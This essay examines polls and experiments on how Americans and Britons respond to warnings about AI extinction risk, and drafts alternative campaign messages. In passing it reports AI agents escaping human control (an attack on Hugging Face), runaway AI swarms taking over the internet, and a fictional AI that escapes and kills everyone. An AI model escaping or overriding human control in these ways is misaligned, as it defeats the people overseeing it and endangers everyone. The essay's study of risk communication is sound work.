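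Since 2023, concern has grown by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives, who had started out slightly more worried. Any limit on how much people can feel would apply to both groups, so differences in belief explain the split better. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", which gave people who trust him a reason to discount them. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Politico's poll found less of a divide, with 17 percent on each side thinking destruction almost certain.

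Nobody can yet tell whether the rise will last. About a month after the September warnings, a third of Americans in the October poll still saw a high risk of extinction, but there was no earlier figure to compare this with. Television viewers in 1983 had stopped thinking about nuclear war within several weeks. For a fair comparison, YouGov would need to ask its question again in the spring of 2027, after some months without a new alarm. It is also impossible to tell from the polls how much of the rise came from the attack and how much from Amodei's warnings or the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

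The attack was also a poor substitute for the crisis Yank-Jacobs had in mind. It made it easier to believe that AI agents can escape human control, but it killed nobody and didn't help people imagine how everyone could die. The public also seems to worry more about people misusing AI. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

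### Do the people in charge imagine it any better?

Anders thought that generals and presidents understood the bomb no better than infantrymen and miners did. The warnings about AI in 2026 seem to be evidence against his view, because some of the loudest came from people who run or work for AI companies.

But people can believe in a danger and warn about it without being able to picture it. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Anders would have said that anyone who can state this figure and go back to work knows the danger without comprehending it. There are also more ordinary explanations, which don't require apocalypse blindness. A researcher may stay because he hopes to reduce the risk, and a chief executive may carry on because he expects a less careful rival to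 build the technology first if he stops. The chief executive may also have noticed that describing a product as dangerous makes it sound powerful.

Amodei's most concrete warning concerned a smaller disaster. According to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway AI models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Perhaps people cannot imagine larger disasters, as Anders held, or perhaps events in the next year are easier to predict than the end of the world.

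Surveys don't suggest that people close to AI see its dangers very differently from everyone else. When YouGov asked about technology ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the tech industry were concerned, compared with 41 percent of all Americans, though many people in the industry have nothing to do with AI. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36 percent of the public. In Chapman's survey, 46 percent of people who used AI every week were afraid it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it.

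Anders also thought that ordinary people stayed calm because they assumed someone more competent was dealing with the danger. That doesn't describe Americans' view of AI. Most distrust the leaders of AI companies, and two thirds of respondents in the October poll said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Even people who completely trusted the insiders might not change their priorities. Someone who accepted a figure a little above Hubinger's 10 percent would still be well below the threshold at which the median American in Coleman's study would put extinction first, and could keep voting based on the price of healthcare.

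## What experiments on AI-risk messages show, and what each view advises

Polls about AI can't show how a warning affects people, because those who have heard one differ in many other ways from those who haven't. To measure the effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare their answers. Few have done this for AI catastrophe, and almost none of their experiments follow up with participants after the survey.

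### Extinction and present harms

Critics of AI extinction warnings often say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human survival, described its present harms or described its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. A control group read nothing.

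Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The extinction headlines raised the rating for catastrophes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating for present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18. One result favours the critics, because people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate it.

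So a few headlines about extinction do not seem to make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. Critics can reply that they were worried about newspapers, foundations and ministries rather than individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) grants that a warning could distract people if it concerned only future systems and played down the harms of existing ones. Campaigners can easily avoid giving such a warning.

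A result from the third experiment is also relevant to numbing. Participants rated how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it happened, and they gave catastrophes, present harms and benefits about the same ratings. The scale stopped at 10, which may explain part of this, but participants could still have given the present harms a lower rating, such as 3.

### A sentence, a ban, a book and a percentage

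The best-known warning about AI is a 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed it, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would happen or what anyone should do about it, so it relies on the signatures and on the comparison with two dangers that readers already recognise.

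In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, many thought other threats were more imminent, and 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27 percent of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and nearly all of that 27 percent left AI out of their top two issues.

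*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the 2023 statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are only a rough guide to what people care about.

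The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement mentions extinction only in its short introduction. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it tells people what to demand, and a reader who distrusts some of the signatories will probably find one to trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether either feature persuades anyone.

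Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their main claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to agree to halt its development. The middle of the book tells the story of one AI that escapes and kills everyone.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and a two-sided discussion of the book at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. However, the audience had chosen to come and already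 thought the risk was far higher than the public does. The study had no control group and did not survey the audience again a month later.

Campaigners also quote probabilities. A common one comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction. That figure may not alarm the median American in Coleman's study, who already put the chance of extinction from all causes at about 5 percent. Quoting a single figure also hides how much experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) divides 111 AI experts into those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they can't. Many of the experts had never heard of basic ideas in AI safety.

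The format of a number also matters. In 2000 Slovic and two colleagues asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When an expert put the risk of violence at 20 percent, 21 percent of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When the expert said that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would become violent, 41 percent refused, presumably because they pictured the violent patients. The risk of human extinction is harder to express as a frequency, because there is no group of planets like ours to count.

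### Frightening and hopeful articles

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read an article about how AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. A second read a more hopeful version that stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and a third read a version that moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

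The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and it also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. People who supported a regulator tended to think that regulation would work, which fits Witte's idea that a warning needs an effective response.

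The frightening article did not make people avoid the subject. Its readers rated themselves more likely than the control group did to look for information and talk about the risk in the next six months, though the effect was small and nobody checked whether they did. They also found the article less credible than the hopeful one. Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution, because she had little time or experience and tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, as a commenter pointed out, so something else about the articles may have caused the differences.

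A real event may do more for credibility than a change of tone. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

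For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They now found catastrophic risk plausible. But these were focus groups with new participants, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, which now admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure for it and no sample size.

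Engagious also considered the order of the script important. The script began with present problems such as jobs and children, moved to Hugging Face and then to future catastrophe, and ended with remedies such as mandatory incident reporting. Nobody tested a different order, so the order may have had no effect.

### Why extinction comes last in the rankings

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, to find out which would make people act. Each of 1,063 Americans saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the one in each set most likely, and the one least likely, to make them do something such as sign a petition. On average, the messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and the messages about existential risk did worst.

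This method ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last can still persuade people. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. The researchers belong to groups that campaign on AI, and their ranking supports a strategy they favour. On the other hand, people who worry about extinction had reason to hope for a different result, and the extinction theme came last or second to last in most age groups and other subgroups.

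Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons, though they admit that nobody has tested any of them on AI warnings: people defend themselves against reminders of death, which is close to Lifton's account; they underestimate exponential growth; and they respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. The first reason is doubtful even outside AI, because about twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and failed to find the effect.

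*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes a British trial with a similar result. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, although the essay doesn't say whether those who had read about extinction signed less often. It adds that the harms that move people tend to be specific, local and possible to fight.

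The low score for jobs differs from the American ranking. People may worry about their jobs without wanting to campaign about them, and participants in Trippenbach's focus groups often thought it was up to them to retrain. An American version of the British trial would help explain the difference and would not cost much. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, estimated that a British and an American study would cost $52,750 together.

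Taken at face value, the rankings suggest that campaigners should talk about children and jobs and leave out extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed for such reasons, for instance on independent audits, would also protect against catastrophe, but they concede that the effort could stop at parental controls for chatbots. That is a real danger, because parents who want safer chatbots have no particular reason to demand limits on systems companies test in private.

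 The ranking also dates from before the attack on Hugging Face, when loss of control was still an abstract idea to most people.

### One message, four ways

The four accounts of numbing lead to different messages. Suppose that a campaign group starts with this one:

> Some AI researchers think that AI could cause human extinction. Ask your representative in Congress to require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems.

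Anders would want readers to imagine the loss and allow themselves to fear it:

> Think of a funeral you have been to and who stood next to you. If AI ended humanity there would be no funeral, because nobody would be left to remember any of us. The swings in the park would still be there. Some of the people who build AI think this could happen. If that frightens you, tell your neighbours why, and ask your representative to require independent safety tests.

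This version gives no figures, which suits a writer who thought deaths could not be added. Johanna's experiment partly supports it, since fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause. But her article described how AI might cause a catastrophe, and nobody has tested a message about a world without mourners. The effect of Schubert's prompt about the long-term future suggests that such a message might help.

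Lifton would worry that readers put the leaflet down at the word "funeral". He would offer them company:

> Most people who try to think about AI ending human life would rather stop. Some of your neighbours are meeting at the library on Thursday at seven to talk about it with a researcher who left an AI company because she was worried. You can just listen. Before we go home, we will write to our representative and ask for independent safety tests.

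The Harvard event is the closest thing to a test of this. It moved newcomers a good deal, but nobody compared them with people who watched the same talk alone. Climate research gives some indirect support. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people, and those that stressed social relevance did the most to get people to share news articles. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks AI campaigners can learn from the climate movement because both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate", as she says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

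A meeting in a library can reach perhaps fifty people, and campaigners have looked for a similar way to reach more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Hearing a familiar voice on a phone may reassure people, but it is not the same as being in a room with someone else who is also afraid.

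Slovic's version begins with one person and ends with a rule:

> Maya is six and sleeps with the hall light on. She would die too if we lost control of AI. Congress will not stay worried about her for long, so her safety should not depend on that worry. Ask your representative for a law that stops companies from releasing their most powerful AI systems until independent testers approve them.

Maya is invented, as any victim of a future catastrophe has to be, but that need not make her less persuasive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of several stories about AI harms, in which the most compelling was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was the only hypothetical one, and the others came from news reports. But the nerve agent may have mattered more than the victim, and the large replications on charitable giving found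 almost no advantage for a single victim.

The second half of Slovic's message has better support and may work without Maya. In the first round of the Engagious tests, people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight also held up when the question was reworded.

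Someone who had read the valuation research would compare two dangers and use units that people can judge:

> Danger A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Weighted by that chance, the deaths come to 8 million, about the population of New York City. Danger B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in New York City, which comes to about 8,000 deaths when weighted the same way. If you think uncontrolled AI could be danger A, you can ask your representative to require independent safety tests.

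Readers who doubt the 1 in 1,000 figure can substitute their own, which none of the other versions allows. The message should also state what the tests would cost, since people can't otherwise judge whether they are worth paying for. But it may not change readers' priorities, since the similar comparison in Coleman's experiment did not. Toma and Bell's aids worked on officials who had to choose between programmes anyway, so this version probably suits congressional advisers better than the general public.

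| Advice | Evidence from AI messages | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Make the loss imaginable and allow fear (Anders) | One student experiment with a frightening article | Descriptions of nuclear injuries, health warnings |
| Give people company and a way to face it (Lifton) | One public event without a control group | Hiroshima interviews, climate messages |
| Show one person (Slovic) | One study of AI stories | Charity experiments, many of which failed to replicate |
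| Rely on procedures (Slovic) | Focus groups and polls that show support for rules | Genocide law, road safety rules |
| Compare options in clear units (valuation research) | None on AI, only on extinction in general | Surveys of officials, valuation of wildlife |

### Vivid stories and unlikely paths

Any of these messages can mislead. Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because all the details have to be true, but often makes it sound more probable. Yudkowsky warned about this in his 2008 chapter, citing an experiment in which professional forecasters rated a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations as more likely than a break in relations for any reason. If a story about AI has four steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story is only 24 percent likely. A reader who has just imagined all four steps will probably guess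 higher.

A vivid story can also point people at the wrong danger. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the well-known thought experiments about AI are easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. Someone frightened by the nerve agent may be satisfied once laboratories lock up the ingredients. Sceptics can easily dismiss a story about an AI that hates people by saying that AI is not conscious. About 5 percent of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement said AI could do no harm because it lacked sentience, sophistication or autonomy.

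Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they don't claim to know the path to catastrophe. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. That is a fair answer if the AI really would be much stronger, which their critics dispute. A campaigner who uses a story can at least tell a second one with a different path, and say that the estimate of risk covers both.

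### Fear, false alarms and consent

The AI experiments so far give little support to the worry that fear drives people away. Johanna's frightened readers said they wanted to learn more, but they were reading for a survey, which doesn't show whether people would keep opening such warnings after receiving them for years. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises against stories of inevitable harm, although it covers AI's effects on society rather than catastrophe. All four rewritten messages ask for the same action, partly to avoid presenting harm as inevitable. The action is small, and a reader may reasonably think it will change nothing. People at a meeting where fifty letters get written have less reason to think so.

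Repeated warnings also carry the risk that false alarms may make people less likely to heed later ones. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. AI warnings are especially vulnerable to this problem when they give a date, as does *AI 2027*, an online scenario that El Louadi groups with the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as predicting humanity's ruin or obsolescence within a decade.

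Successful warnings can look like false alarms too. Programmers spent years repairing computers before the year 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Anders's Noah would gladly have accepted a reputation for raising false alarms. Campaigners can protect some of their credibility for later warnings by saying what would happen without the proposed tests, and by naming in advance the results that would make the danger seem smaller. Leaving out the date also helps, but it makes the danger easier to ignore.

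The last objection is that a message that works by stirring emotion bypasses people's judgement. Anders would answer that calm people have not judged the danger either, because they have not taken in what it is. Someone who learns what burns look like before choosing a nuclear strike is better informed as well as more upset. But people's feelings can be too strong for the facts as well as too weak, and a speaker who is sure of the danger will find it hard to notice when listeners fear too much.

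Campaigners can check whether a message persuades people or only startles them by presenting it with counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a test of arguments for AI risk on about 570 people. It is a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence. People who read only the arguments raised their risk estimates by 1.3 percent on average. When people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The Harvard audience heard a two-sided discussion and still became more worried, but it had come to hear about a book with that title.

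A fair message should also still work after readers learn how it was written. The comparison of the two dangers passes this test easily because the arithmetic is on the page, and so does the invitation to the library. The funeral probably passes, because it asks readers to imagine something that would be true if humanity ended. The Maya example is more doubtful, and a campaign that uses Maya should say on the same page that she doesn't exist.
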